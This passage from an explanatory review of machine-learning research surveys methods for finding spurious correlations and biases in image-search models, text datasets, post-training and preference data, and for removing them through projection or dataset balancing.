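score = share of top results with the term − share of all pictures with the term

If 30% of all faces smile and 45% of the top results for "good" do, the score for "smiling" is +0.15.

To check whether chance could explain a score, the researchers resample the data 1,000 times and recalculate it each time. They report a term if the middle 95% of these values excludes zero and the score is at least 0.05 above or below zero. In the example, this interval would run from about 0.05 to 0.25 with 100 top results. With 20, it would run from about −0.07 to 0.37, so they would not report the term.

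A long list of terms will still produce false alarms, because about one in 20 unrelated terms will pass a 95% test by chance. Parent and colleagues describe no correction for this. The method can also find only what appears in the captions, so it would have missed the metal token in the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues unless the captions described it.

### Does a biased captioner matter?

The captioner may have biases of its own. Parent and colleagues argue that these can change the size of a score but not its direction. Let p be the true share of pictures with a smile. Suppose the captioner mentions a smile in a share α of the pictures that have one (its true-positive rate) and in a share β of those that don't (its false-positive rate). The share of captions that mention a smile is then:

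observed share = αp + β(1 − p) = β + (α − β)p

Subtracting the share for the full collection from the share for the top results cancels the β that stands alone:

observed difference = (α − β) × true difference

If the captioner does better than chance, α − β is positive and the score has the correct sign. With α = 70% and β = 10%, the observed shares in the example are 28% and 37%, so the score shrinks from 0.15 to 0.09.

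The cancellation works only if the error rates are the same in the top results as in the full collection. If the top results have their own rates, α′ and β′, and a true share p′, two more terms appear:

observed difference = (α − β) × true difference + (α′ − α)p′ + (β′ − β)(1 − p′)

Suppose 30% of faces smile both in the top results and overall, but the search model ranks broad smiles higher. The captioner may also detect broad smiles more easily, and so report 90% of the smiles in the top results compared with 70% overall. The score would be +0.06 even though the true difference is zero. If only 27% of the top faces smiled, the true difference would be −0.03, but the score would still be about +0.03.

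Captioners and search models share weaknesses. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) compares them on nine visual patterns, such as orientation and counting. LLaVA-1.5, which uses CLIP's image encoder, tended to fail on the same patterns as CLIP, with a correlation above 0.7. Parent and colleagues checked their results with two alternative captioners, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL. Qwen3-VL's image encoder started from SigLIP 2, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), and an earlier SigLIP model is one of the five models that Parent and colleagues audited.

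A captioner's errors can also depend on who is in the picture. In *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning*, Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) labelled the perceived gender and skin colour of 28,315 people in COCO photographs. Captions of lighter- and darker-skinned people differed in quality, sentiment and word choice, and the differences were larger for newer captioning systems. A query that changes the mix of people among the top results may therefore also change the captioner's error rates.

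The appendix to *SPELUNKA* does not answer this objection. It proves that with k top results from n pictures, the observed difference is within ε of (α − β) times the true difference with a probability of at least 1 − δ, where:

ε = √[ ½ (1/k + 1/n) · ln(4/δ) ]

For the top 100 of 2,000 pictures and a probability of 95%, ε is about 0.15. This ε accounts for sampling error, but the proof still uses the same α and β for both sets.

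A comparison with existing labels is more reassuring. For types of jewellery and for happy faces, all three captioners produced captions whose frequencies were close to those from the labels. But a ring is easy to recognise, and the largest shifts the researchers found concern race. The same comparison could be made for race, because the faces in that test came from FairFace, which includes race labels.

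### What the searches found

In the test with the clearest result, Parent and colleagues took photographs of televisions from Dollar Street, a collection of household pictures from around the world, and turned a random half black and white. They then searched for "expensive" with a CLIP model. None of the top 20 pictures was black and white, and SPELUNKA identified this as the strongest association. If colour had made no difference, the chance of such a result would have been about one in a million. Since the researchers chose the altered pictures at random, the loss of colour itself must have lowered their rank.

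The finding about smiles is harder to interpret. When the researchers searched FairFace for "good", Apple's AIMv2 model ranked smiling faces disproportionately high. They describe this as a false link between smiling and being a good person. But the smiles were not randomly assigned, so the model may have responded to something that often accompanies them, such as studio portrait lighting. "Good" could also refer to a good mood or a good photograph.

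For the query "person", 20 terms passed the test in at least one of the five models. To check whether these associations came from the models or were specific to FairFace, the researchers repeated the search on UTKFace, another face dataset. The score had the same sign on both datasets in 14 of the 15 combinations of term and model they compared. The table shows some of them.

| Term | Model | Score on FairFace | Score on UTKFace |
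|---|---|---|---|
| Asian woman | AIMv2 | +0.187 | +0.168 |
| Asian man | AIMv2 | +0.169 | +0.119 |
| Smiling | AIMv2 | +0.123 | +0.060 |
| Smiling woman | SigLIP | +0.077 | +0.150 |
| Shirt | CLIP, base size | +0.061 | +0.004 |
| Smiling | CLIP trained on LAION-2B | −0.087 | +0.020 |

This is good evidence that the larger tilts, such as AIMv2's towards Asian faces, are not limited to one collection. The smaller ones are less certain, since only eight of the 15 scores reached 0.05 again. The same process captioned both collections, so a consistent captioning error would appear in both.

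The researchers did not examine the models' training data, so they could not tell where a bias came from. Tracing it would require searching that data, which other researchers have tried for text with sparse autoencoders. The scores also do not measure harm, which Parent and colleagues leave to people to judge. Ranking Asian faces higher for "person" matters much more if an application shows only the first 20 pictures than if it shows them all.

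They also tested how well the terms explain a ranking. For each of six queries, they took the terms with the largest scores and used a CLIP model to measure how well each picture matched each term. They then trained a classifier to predict from these numbers which pictures were in the top 5%. The table gives the classifier's AUROC, which is the probability that it ranks a random picture from the top 5% above a random picture from the rest. Chance is 0.5. The last two columns use groups of similar pictures or picture regions instead of terms.

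| Query | 2 terms | 16 terms | 16 picture groups | 16 region groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jewellery | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Person | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Face | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| TV | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Home | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| Street view | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Average | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.68 |

The high average of 0.93 does not show that the associations are spurious. The ranking and the classifier's inputs come from the same CLIP embeddings, and a term such as "ring" may predict the ranking for "jewellery" only because the two words have similar meanings. Testing 16 randomly chosen terms would show how much SPELUNKA's selection adds, but the paper does not include this comparison.

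The researchers also tested SPELUNKA on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds placed on land or water backgrounds. SPELUNKA extracted words such as "ocean" and "forest" from the captions, which shows that it can detect backgrounds, but the researchers did not report whether a model ranked the birds by background.

### Removing an association by projection

Once an auditor has found an association, a developer can try to remove it by projection, which Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed in 2016 for gender in word embeddings. Let v be the embedding of the query and c the embedding of "smiling", scaled to length 1. Projection subtracts the part of v that points along c:

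v′ = v − (v · c)c

The new query is at a right angle to the "smiling" direction, so that direction no longer affects the match. With this query, smiling faces were about as common in AIMv2's top results for "good" as in the whole collection. Projection also brought the black-and-white televisions back to roughly their share of the collection.

Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023) removed several directions at once in *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*. They put the embeddings of these directions into the columns of a matrix A and multiplied the query by I − A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ. With a large CLIP model, this raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 45.3% to 61.4%, but lowered it from 72.8% to 71.1% in a test of hair colour with gender as the shortcut.

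Chuang and colleagues suggest that a few prompts may describe a concept too imprecisely. They added a condition that prompts which differ only in gender, such as one for a male doctor and one for a female doctor, should have similar embeddings, which raised the two figures to 68.8% and 76.1%. A single direction may also miss part of a bias. In *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) found demographic bias spread across several groups of directions.

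Gerych, Parent and colleagues (2026), four of whom worked on SPELUNKA, proved in *Wring Out the Bias* that projection can also strengthen other associations. Suppose a query of length 1 has a component of 0.6 along "smiling" and 0.3 along an unrelated direction for youth. Removing the "smiling" component leaves a vector of length 0.8. Cosine similarity divides by this length, so the query's similarity to youth rises from 0.3 to 0.3/0.8 = 0.375, an increase of 25%.

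The division alone does not change the order of the pictures for one query, since it divides every score by the same number. But with smiles removed, youth and the other remaining properties have more influence on the order. If the two directions are not at right angles, projection also directly increases or reduces the association with youth. In MIT EECS's *Solving the "Whac-a-mole dilemma"*, an article about this research, Marzyeh Ghassemi gives the example of a search for clinical staff, where removing racial bias could amplify gender bias.

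Gerych and colleagues propose rotating the query instead. They replace the removed part with a vector of the same length that is equally similar to each group, such as smiling and unsmiling faces. The query keeps its length, so its similarity to any direction perpendicular to the concept stays the same. In their experiments, rotation usually changed other biases less than projection did.

But it was not always better. When they removed gender from a hair-colour task, the accuracy gap for age grew from 1.6 percentage points to 5.1 with projection and 4.1 with rotation. The gap for skin tone grew from 5.3 points to 6.4 with projection and 8.9 with rotation. Parent and colleagues report only the change in the term they removed, but a developer could run SPELUNKA again after either correction to see which other associations had grown.

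### Searching for errors instead

Earlier methods search for groups of pictures that a classifier gets wrong. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma et al., 2022) gives the example of a model that detects collapsed lungs partly by the chest drains used to treat them, and so misses patients who have no drain yet. Domino groups pictures by their embeddings, their correct labels and the model's predictions, then finds a phrase that describes each group. In 1,235 tests with known problem groups, it found 36% of the groups, 12 percentage points more than the methods before it.

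*RaVL* (Varma, Delbrouck and colleagues, 2024) groups similar regions across a labelled set of pictures, checks which groups push a model towards wrong answers, and ranks those groups by how much accuracy changes when they are present. For example, a model that uses flowers to identify butterflies will make mistakes on butterflies without flowers and on other animals with flowers.

Varma and colleagues tested RaVL on 654 models that they had fine-tuned on data with planted correlations. Its precision among its top ten results averaged 61.8%, compared with 17.1% for Domino and 21.2% for random choice. For the strongest correlations, RaVL's precision reached 91.1%.

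Domino and RaVL need correct labels, so neither can audit a search for "good". But they show that an association leads to mistakes, which SPELUNKA does not. The picture and region groups in the AUROC table are versions of these methods that Parent and colleagues adapted to work without labels, so those results are weak evidence of how the originals perform on the task they were built for.

### Reading associations from a model's weights

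In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (September 2026), Chen, Li and Peng looked for spurious links inside vision transformers, a common type of image model. They trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce part of each layer's computation with a few active features at a time. Many features correspond to recognisable concepts, such as wheels or windows. The transcoder's weights show how strongly each feature can influence features in later layers, regardless of the image. Chen and colleagues call the resulting network of concepts a circuit.

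To test whether the circuits matter, they disabled the ten most important concepts for each of 50 classes. CLIP's accuracy fell from 60% to 22%, while disabling random concepts did not lower it. They then searched for concepts that were strongly linked to a class but rarely appeared in pictures of it. In a model trained on ImageNet, they found graffiti linked to freight cars and bird feeders linked to hummingbirds, two shortcuts that earlier researchers had also identified.

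Chen and colleagues also used circuits to correct a classifier on Waterbirds. They compared the circuits for pictures with land and water backgrounds and disabled the features that appeared in only one of the two circuits. Accuracy on waterbirds over land rose from 48% to 71%, while accuracy on landbirds over land fell from 98% to 95%. This step required them to know that the background was the problem.

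The search doesn't require such a suspicion, but Chen and colleagues show examples from only two classes, and their rule misses an important kind of shortcut. They treat a concept as causal if it is strongly linked to a class and often appears with it. In a model that recognises cows by their pasture, grass would meet both conditions, so the rule would count it as causal.

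## Searching a text dataset for unexpected pairs of concepts

An auditor who uses SPELUNKA has to choose a query, such as "good". In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe a way to search text without a query. They label every document in a dataset with thousands of concepts, then look for pairs that appear together unexpectedly often. They posted the work in December 2025 and presented it in 2026 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

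Zhou and colleagues also labelled concepts in text, but they chose two or three per dataset in advance. Jiang and colleagues used a list of about 61,500 concepts that nobody had to think up.

### From a text to a list of concepts

The labels come from a sparse autoencoder. When a language model reads a text, it represents each token (a word or part of a word) by a long list of numbers, x. A single number in x usually responds to several unrelated things, so a person can't read much from it. The autoencoder rewrites x as a longer list, a, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then tries to rebuild x from a:

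a = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

The autoencoder learns the matrices W_enc and W_dec and the lists b_enc and b_dec. In the simplest version, σ replaces negative values with zero. Each entry of a is a feature, and each column of W_dec is one feature's direction. If only features 42 and 977 are active, with values 3 and 1.5, then x̂ is b_dec plus 3 times the first direction plus 1.5 times the second.

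Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty for active features:

loss = ‖x̂ − x‖² + λ Σ |aᵢ|

A larger λ leaves fewer features active. Many newer versions drop the penalty and keep only the K largest features. Either way, the autoencoder has to describe each token with few features, so it does best when each feature captures something that recurs in many texts, such as dogs or apologies.

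Jiang and colleagues used an existing autoencoder from the company Goodfire, trained on activations from Meta's language model Llama 3.3 70B as it processed a collection of a million chatbot conversations. The autoencoder has 65,536 features, of which about 121 are active on an average token.

A language model names each feature by describing the difference between ten passages in which the feature is active and ten in which it isn't. Names were available for 61,521 features. To label a document, the researchers take each feature's highest value anywhere in the text and count its concept as present if the feature was active. Llama only processes the text, so the text can come from people or from any other model.

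### Normalised PMI

The researchers score each pair of features by normalised PMI, or NPMI, which is the PMI divided by −log₂ p(x, y). A score of 1 means the two features only ever appear together. Suppose that of 1,000 texts, 12 are in Croatian, 15 contain many emojis and 10 have both features. If the features were independent, the expected number of texts with both would be 0.18. The PMI is log₂ (10/0.18) = 5.8 bits, the divisor is −log₂ 0.01 = 6.6, and the NPMI is 0.87.

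Most high-scoring pairs are obvious, like "dog" and "pet". The researchers therefore compared embeddings of the two names and kept only pairs whose names differed in meaning. In tests with planted links, they required an NPMI above 0.8 and a name similarity below 0.2. For real data, they lowered the NPMI threshold to 0.6.

High NPMI thresholds favour pairs of concepts that are rare and almost always occur together. Suppose that of 1,000 reviews, 500 mention food, 600 are positive and 400 are both. Then 80% of the reviews that mention food are positive, compared with 40% of the others, a large enough difference for a classifier to exploit. But the pair's NPMI is only 0.31, so the search would discard it. The researchers also considered a measure that handles such cases better, the share of texts with one concept that also contain the other, but rejected it because too many pairs scored highly.

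### Almost 1.9 billion pairs

With 61,521 named features, there are 61,521 × 61,520 / 2 pairs, or almost 1.9 billion. If one unrelated pair in a million passed the thresholds, the auditor would have to read through about 1,900 false positives.

Unrelated features are most likely to get a high score by chance when they are rare. Two unrelated features that are each active in only one of 5,000 texts have a 1 in 5,000 chance of sharing that text, which would give them a perfect NPMI of 1. A thousand such features form about 500,000 pairs, so about 100 pairs would score 1 by chance. The problem disappears quickly as features become more common. Two features that are each active in ten of 1,000 texts must share at least six to reach an NPMI of 0.8. Unrelated features have about a 3 in 100 billion chance of doing so, so even 1.9 billion such pairs would probably produce no false positives.

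That is why the researchers ignore very rare features. *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders*, an earlier version of the work that its first authors posted as Nick and Lily, warns that many candidates are also false finds caused by a badly named feature or by one token that activates both features. The later version filters out pairs that mostly fire on the same or neighbouring tokens, along with features whose names concern only grammar or formatting. A person still has to check the remaining pairs by reading the texts behind them.

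### Planted links and offensive comments

To test the search, Jiang and colleagues mixed ten texts written by a language model with 990 from the Pile, a public collection of training text. The planted texts were of three types: Croatian with many emojis, baseball rules explained in slang, and conservative economic opinions in an academic tone. The search returned candidate pairs related to each type. It still did so in a corpus of 10,000 texts when only 0.1% were planted.

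The researchers identified the right pairs by looking for keywords in the names. For example, "Russian" and "Slavic" counted as Croatian, and "endearment" counted as slang. An auditor who didn't know about the planted texts would have to notice these pairs among all the other candidates.

For comparison, the researchers split the 10,000 texts into ten batches and asked a language model to list up to ten correlations in each. The table shows the number of batches in which the model listed the planted correlation. The economic texts appear twice because they link economics to both a tone and a political position.

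| Planted link | 0.2% planted | 0.5% planted | 1% planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croatian and emojis | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Baseball and slang | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Economics and academic tone | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Economics and conservative views | 1 | 3 | 6 |

Asking a language model directly is unreliable, and in the smaller test, shuffling the texts changed the answer. But the comparison is a little unfair to the language model, which could make only ten suggestions per batch, while the search could return any number of pairs. The study mainly used Gemini 2.5 Flash, partly for its low cost, and a stronger model might do better. Even so, when at least 0.5% of the texts were planted, Gemini found every link in at least one batch.

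The researchers then searched 5,000 comments from CivilComments, a collection of internet comments with toxicity labels. Features for offensive language co-occurred with features for race, gender and religion. When a language model was asked directly in the earlier version of the experiment, it mentioned only religion. A second language model checked the broader concepts in a sample of the comments and confirmed most of the links.

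The pairs from the search also had a higher NPMI after this kind of check than pairs suggested by a language model or by a topic model, an older method that groups words. This is partly because the search selects pairs for high NPMI and the other methods don't. The finding about offensive language is also less surprising than the planted links, since the collection is meant for studying toxic comments. And a comment that mentions a group and contains offensive language may be attacking the group or objecting to an attack on it.

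In 5,000 texts from the Pile, features for questions and answers co-occurred with features for software, and features for biography co-occurred with features for category labels. The first link came from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and the second from Wikipedia. The source of the documents is a confounder here, as it was for the texts in African American Language in C4.

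### "I hope it is correct"

The most complete case concerns Tulu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI made by post-training Llama 3.1. The institute published the training data, including about 940,000 prompts with example responses for fine-tuning. Jiang and colleagues searched 10,000 of these examples for prompt features that co-occur with response features.

Responses to prompts that contained mathematics, lists or LaTeX (a notation for formulas) tended to activate features for hope. When the researchers read the examples, they found solutions to maths problems that included the sentence "I hope it is correct". A language model asked to find correlations in the same data missed this one. Many of its suggestions were trivial, for example that requests for translation into English receive English translations.

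The researchers compared parts of the dataset and identified five properties of prompts that might trigger the sentence. They then had a language model write new problems that varied these properties separately. A problem could have two or three numbered parts, one part, or one part with its information set out as a list. It could involve a named character, an unnamed character or no character. Some problems were about mathematics and others about coding.

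Tulu had learned to write the sentence when a problem had several parts and a character. The pattern partly carried over to coding problems, where Tulu wrote the sentence less often for single-part questions without a character. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's post-trained version of the same base model, never wrote it.

The developers' instructions to the model that generated the data explain the pattern. *Tulu 3* (2024) includes the instruction for writing hard maths problems, which required each problem to fit the description of a particular person and have at most two sub-problems. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), about a later model from the same institute, includes the same instruction and the one for writing solutions, which tells the model to finish with the final answer and the words "I hope it is correct". Jiang and colleagues confirm that this wording in Tulu's data also came from a formatting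 instruction.

Characters and numbered parts therefore appear with the sentence only because the same procedure produced all three. A model wrote these examples as instructed, so they are not strictly naturally occurring data. But the developers had no apparent reason to teach Tulu to express hope when a coding problem includes a character.

### Starting from the model's behaviour

Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, found the same sentence by working in the opposite direction, from odd Tulu responses back to their cause in the data. A language model first describes each training prompt and each training response in ten short phrases. For an odd response, the method then finds the 1,000 most similar response descriptions in the data and counts which properties their prompts share.

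The link appears in more than 100,000 examples, and 93% of the responses to prompts with parts marked "1." and "2." contain the sentence. Murray and colleagues also tested causation, which a search of the data cannot do. They removed the sentence from the training data and fine-tuned the model again, and the model never used the sentence.

This was a fairly easy case because more than a tenth of the dataset contains the link, so a sample of 10,000 should include about 1,000 examples. Rarer patterns can affect a model too. Tulu learns from only 220 prompts that the Allen Institute made it, yet it sometimes says that the institute also made other companies' models. A sample of 10,000 would contain two or three of those prompts, too few for the search to find the pattern.

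The sentence does no harm, but other links in the same data do. In one of Tulu's maths datasets, 23% of the prompts contain LaTeX, compared with 0.07% in the others, and 65% of the responses use SymPy, a Python library for algebra. Tulu can't run Python, so it sometimes makes up SymPy's output. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to maths questions without changing their meaning, Tulu used SymPy 50% more often and got more answers wrong.

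Tulu also sometimes answers formally worded questions with unrequested code. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the training data, 85% of them in a single coding dataset. The method traced the behaviour to elaborate vocabulary in general rather than to this one word.

### What people reward

Developers also train models on preference data, in which people choose the better of two responses to a prompt. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to find which concepts influence these choices in seven datasets. They subtracted the embedding of one response from that of the other and trained an autoencoder on the differences. Each feature represents a way two responses can differ, such as the use of emojis.

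Their autoencoders have only 32 features, about four of which are active for each pair of responses. For each feature, they estimate how it changes the chance of being chosen, while controlling for the length of the responses:

P(A chosen) = σ(α + β · feature + γ · difference in length)

The function σ turns any number into a probability. With 32 features and one outcome, they need only 32 tests per dataset instead of 1.9 billion. They also drop any feature whose name doesn't predict when the feature is active on new examples. The features capture about 67% of the improvement over chance that a full reward model achieves. A reward model is trained to predict people's choices so that developers can use its scores in further training.

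In data from LMArena, a website where users compare chatbots, a refusal lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In the examples the researchers read, the refused requests were often toxic and the winning response complied. The researchers swapped the winning and losing responses in the 1,000 examples where the refusal feature was strongest, then trained a new reward model. Accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing gives 25%), and other scores hardly changed.

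A finding from another dataset, Community Alignment, is closer to the example of the cow on the beach. Annotators were 34 percentage points less likely to choose responses that emphasised sustainability, even though 75% of them described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. The researchers read the examples and concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to most of the prompts. A reward model trained on this data could still learn to penalise the topic itself, even when a user has asked about it.

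Movva and colleagues point out that their features may not have caused people's choices. This matters less for predicting a model's behaviour than for studying the annotators, because a model can learn a correlation whether or not it is causal.

### Do the features depend on the autoencoder?

A search can only return concepts that the autoencoder has learned, and a second autoencoder may learn different ones. Studies from 2025 and 2026 found large differences between autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, instead varied the amount of training data and compared autoencoders for the same small language model with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. Only 2% of the features closely matched a feature of the reference after training on 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million.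 Yet all the autoencoders reconstructed the activations nearly as well as the reference, so good reconstruction doesn't show that the features are reproducible.

Defenders reply that the differences are less serious than they look. According to Ghosh and colleagues, Lan and colleagues found that different autoencoders' features cover similar spaces overall. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features carry little information and fall into groups that recur between runs. They suggest that each run divides up the same content differently.

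That would not explain failures on artificial data, where the true features are known. In *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a common type of autoencoder recovered about 3,000 true features almost perfectly, with an average similarity of 0.98, but the similarity fell to 0.18 with about 12,000 features. The researchers propose finding the best combination of features for each input by repeated adjustment instead of in one step. This method recovered the true features almost perfectly in all 16 artificial settings. On real vision and language models, its feature directions were 17.6% more consistent between runs than the average of six existing methods.

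In a correlation search, unstable features are more likely to cause a missed link than a false one, because anyone can check a reported pair against the texts. The sentence about hope, for example, is in Tulu's data regardless of which autoencoder finds it. A search that finds no pairs is much less informative, and an auditor could learn more by repeating it with several autoencoders.

The reader model also limits what the search can find. Goodfire's autoencoder was trained on chatbot conversations, and Jiang and colleagues found that retrieving documents with its features worked best on similar text. Goodfire also removed many harmful features, which may be why about 4,000 of the 65,536 have no name. Some of the missing concepts are probably ones that someone auditing a dataset for bias would want to find.

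Sparse autoencoders have also done poorly in other roles. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) reviews two large evaluations in which simpler methods were better at detecting a given concept or making a model express it. Google DeepMind's interpretability team lowered the method's priority after these results. Peng and colleagues argue that these tasks start from a known concept, whereas autoencoders are most useful when nobody knows which concept to look for. Two of them also worked on the preference study, so they have a stake in the method. But their distinction fits the evidence from Tulu, where researchers used the autoencoder to form a hypothesis and ordinary prompts to test it.

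Whether a link is a problem depends on the task, as with the link between AI and misbehaviour, so it can't be determined from either step. A developer predicting which comments moderators will remove might want a model to use the link between religion and offensive language, but a developer judging each comment on what it says would not.

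## Which correlations count as spurious, and can balancing the data remove them?

An audit can find thousands of correlations in a dataset, and someone then has to decide which ones a model should ignore. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) proposed a rule that doesn't require this judgement. They argued that in language understanding, every correlation between a label and a single simple feature, such as a word, is spurious. Their critics questioned both this definition and the usual remedy of balancing the data, which means adding, deleting or reweighting examples until a feature no longer predicts the label.

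### The case against single words

Gardner and colleagues start from the fact that a word's meaning depends on context. "Amazing" usually appears in positive film reviews, but a reviewer can also write "not amazing" or use the word sarcastically. A model that predicts a positive rating from the word alone has learned how often it appears in positive reviews, not how to read a review. They conclude that a dataset for teaching or testing understanding should contain each word equally often with each label. They call a task that meets this condition a competency problem.

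The rule depends on the goal. Gardner and colleagues accept that "amazing" is a useful clue for someone who only wants to sort film reviews accurately. The argument also has a gap, because the fact that no single word settles the label doesn't imply that a word should leave the odds unchanged. A fluent speaker who overheard only the word "amazing" would be right to guess that it was praise.

### Larger datasets expose smaller biases

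Real datasets rarely meet the condition, and Gardner and colleagues use a simple model of data collection to explain why. A person draws an example from an ideal, balanced source. If the example contains "amazing" and is negative, the person rejects it with probability r and draws again. For every positive example with the word, 1 − r negative ones are kept on average, so 1/(2 − r) of the examples with the word are positive. With r = 1/13, that is 52%. Nobody collects data in exactly this way, but the result resembles the biases found in real datasets.

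To test a word, they compare its positive share p with the expected 50%, where n is the number of examples that contain the word:

z = (p − 0.5) / √(0.25/n)

| Examples with the word | Positive | z |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52 | 0.4 |
| 10,000 | 5,200 | 4 |
| 1,000,000 | 520,000 | 40 |

The bias is the same in every row, but the evidence for it grows with the square root of n. Collecting more data in the same way therefore makes the bias easier to detect but does not reduce it.

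Gardner and colleagues applied the test to 28,000 words in SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for natural language inference. Testing so many words would normally produce hundreds of false alarms, so they divided the significance level of 0.01 by the number of words, which raises the threshold to a z of about 5. With two equally likely labels, a word with a 52% share would fall below this threshold at 10,000 examples and exceed it at just over 15,000. SNLI has three labels, so the expected share there is one third. Many words exceeded the threshold, including common ones such as "for" and "to", but far fewer did in a random quarter of the data.

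A high z shows that a bias exists, but the bias may be tiny. Even with a z of 40, a model that relied on the word in the table would be right only 52% of the time. To find out whether models respond to such words, the researchers took a model trained on SNLI and gave it single words as input. The 50 words with the highest z for a label raised that label's probability by 8 to 15 percentage points more than the 50 with the lowest. But the researchers acknowledge that one-word inputs are unnatural. Some words also have a high z because their bias is large, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of small biases.

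The statistic is also used to clean data. *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2022) introduces a filter that rejects examples contributing to high z values. In *FinNLI* (2025), a dataset about finance, this filter lowered the z of "might" from 56.75 to 25.82, which is still very high. Part of the drop may come from having fewer examples, since randomly discarding four fifths of the examples with "might" would have lowered z by about as much without weakening the correlation.

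Another remedy is to edit texts by hand. Gardner and colleagues prove, under strong assumptions, that the edited texts will be unbiased in practice only if about half of the edits change the label. In one set of edited BoolQ questions, edits changed the answer 43% of the time for the median word, and most of the biases disappeared. In a set of IMDB reviews, every edit reversed the sentiment, and the edited reviews were about as biased as the originals. For example, if 60% of the reviews that contain "plot" are positive, and an editor reverses the sentiment of each one but keeps the word "plot", 60% of the edited reviews will be negative.

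That result applies to the edited reviews alone. In a training set with both versions of each review, any word the editor left unchanged occurs equally often with each label. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) had already trained classifiers on such a combined set in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*. Classifiers trained on only the original or only the edited texts failed on the other kind, while classifiers trained on both did well on each.

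### Pizza, sushi and negation

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replied with an artificial grammar that generates sentences such as "the pizza was delicious". The sentiment of a sentence depends only on its verb, which may be negated, and its adjective. A number α, between −1 and 1, determines how strongly the food is linked to the sentiment:

| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
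| Pizza | (1 + α)/4 | (1 − α)/4 |
| Sushi | (1 − α)/4 | (1 + α)/4 |

If α is 0.6, 40% of all sentences praise pizza and 10% criticise it, so 80% of sentences about pizza are positive. Yet replacing "pizza" with "sushi" never changes a sentence's sentiment. A feature can therefore correlate with a label that does not depend on it.

Two more numbers set how often sentences are negated. β₊ is the share of positive sentences like "was delicious" rather than "wasn't disappointing", and β₋ is the share of negative sentences like "was disappointing" rather than "wasn't delicious". If both are one half, "delicious" and "wasn't" each appear equally often in positive and negative sentences. Both words then pass the test for a competency problem, but changing either one reverses the sentiment, so a label can depend on a word that does not correlate with it.

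Every word passes only if α is 0 and both βs are one half, so people would have to write "wasn't disappointing" as often as "was delicious". If they instead avoid negation 90% of the time, whatever their opinion, positive adjectives appear in 90% of positive sentences and 10% of negative ones, a strong correlation that few people would call a bias.

Eisenstein concludes that only someone with knowledge of the task can tell which correlations are spurious. Kaushik and colleagues had made a similar distinction, counting an association as spurious if it comes from a confounder and not from a causal effect. Eisenstein also gives a practical reason for treating "pizza" and "amazing" differently. It is easier to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza than reviewers for whom "amazing" is an insult, so a model that relies on "pizza" is more likely to fail on new data.

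One example is enough to prove each of these two logical points. Applying them to real text is harder because, as Eisenstein acknowledges, nobody can write down a complete causal model of language. The causal test also treats "wasn't" and "delicious" alike, although negation words were among the shortcuts that first worried researchers.

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, deal with negation by dividing the features that researchers call spurious into two kinds. Some are irrelevant, such as the name of a film's director. Changing the name doesn't affect the reviewer's verdict, so a model should ignore it. Others, such as the word "not", are necessary but not sufficient. A model needs to notice "not" to tell whether a review is positive, but it has to use the word together with those around it.

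### Too little balancing and too much

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, accept the premise about single words but argue that balancing the data cannot solve the problem. Their first example is a training set of four phrases: "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs once with each label, so the set is balanced for single words. A model can still memorise the four phrases and then classify "not very good" as positive because it contains "very good". Removing this shortcut would require balancing pairs of words, and the same argument applies to longer phrases.

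The example shows that balancing single words is not enough. "Very good" is less clearly a spurious feature, because the phrase does express approval. The model errs because it has not learned how "not" changes the phrase's meaning.

Schwartz and Stanovsky use the XOR function, whose output is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, to show that balancing can also go too far. Neither input predicts the output alone, but the pair determines it. To balance the pairs, they add the four possible pairs again, each marked with a star and given the opposite output. The resulting eight examples still follow a rule, which is to apply XOR and reverse the answer if there is a star, although Schwartz and Stanovsky say that no model could learn the function from them. After balancing, predicting the output requires both inputs and the star.

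Balancing removes all of the information only if it covers combinations of words as long as the longest text, so that every complete text appears equally often with each label. Nobody proposes this, but some developers filter out the examples that a model solves easily, and filtering with a powerful enough model would leave nothing to learn from. Schwartz and Stanovsky describe an arms race in which developers filter more aggressively, and then larger models solve the new datasets. On HellaSWAG, a filtered test of common sense, the best score rose from 47% to 93% within a couple of years. Schwartz and Stanovsky suspect that larger models find subtler shortcuts, but a rising score could also mean that the models have learned more of the task. Their paper leaves open whether some intermediate amount of balancing would remove the shortcuts and keep the rest of the information.

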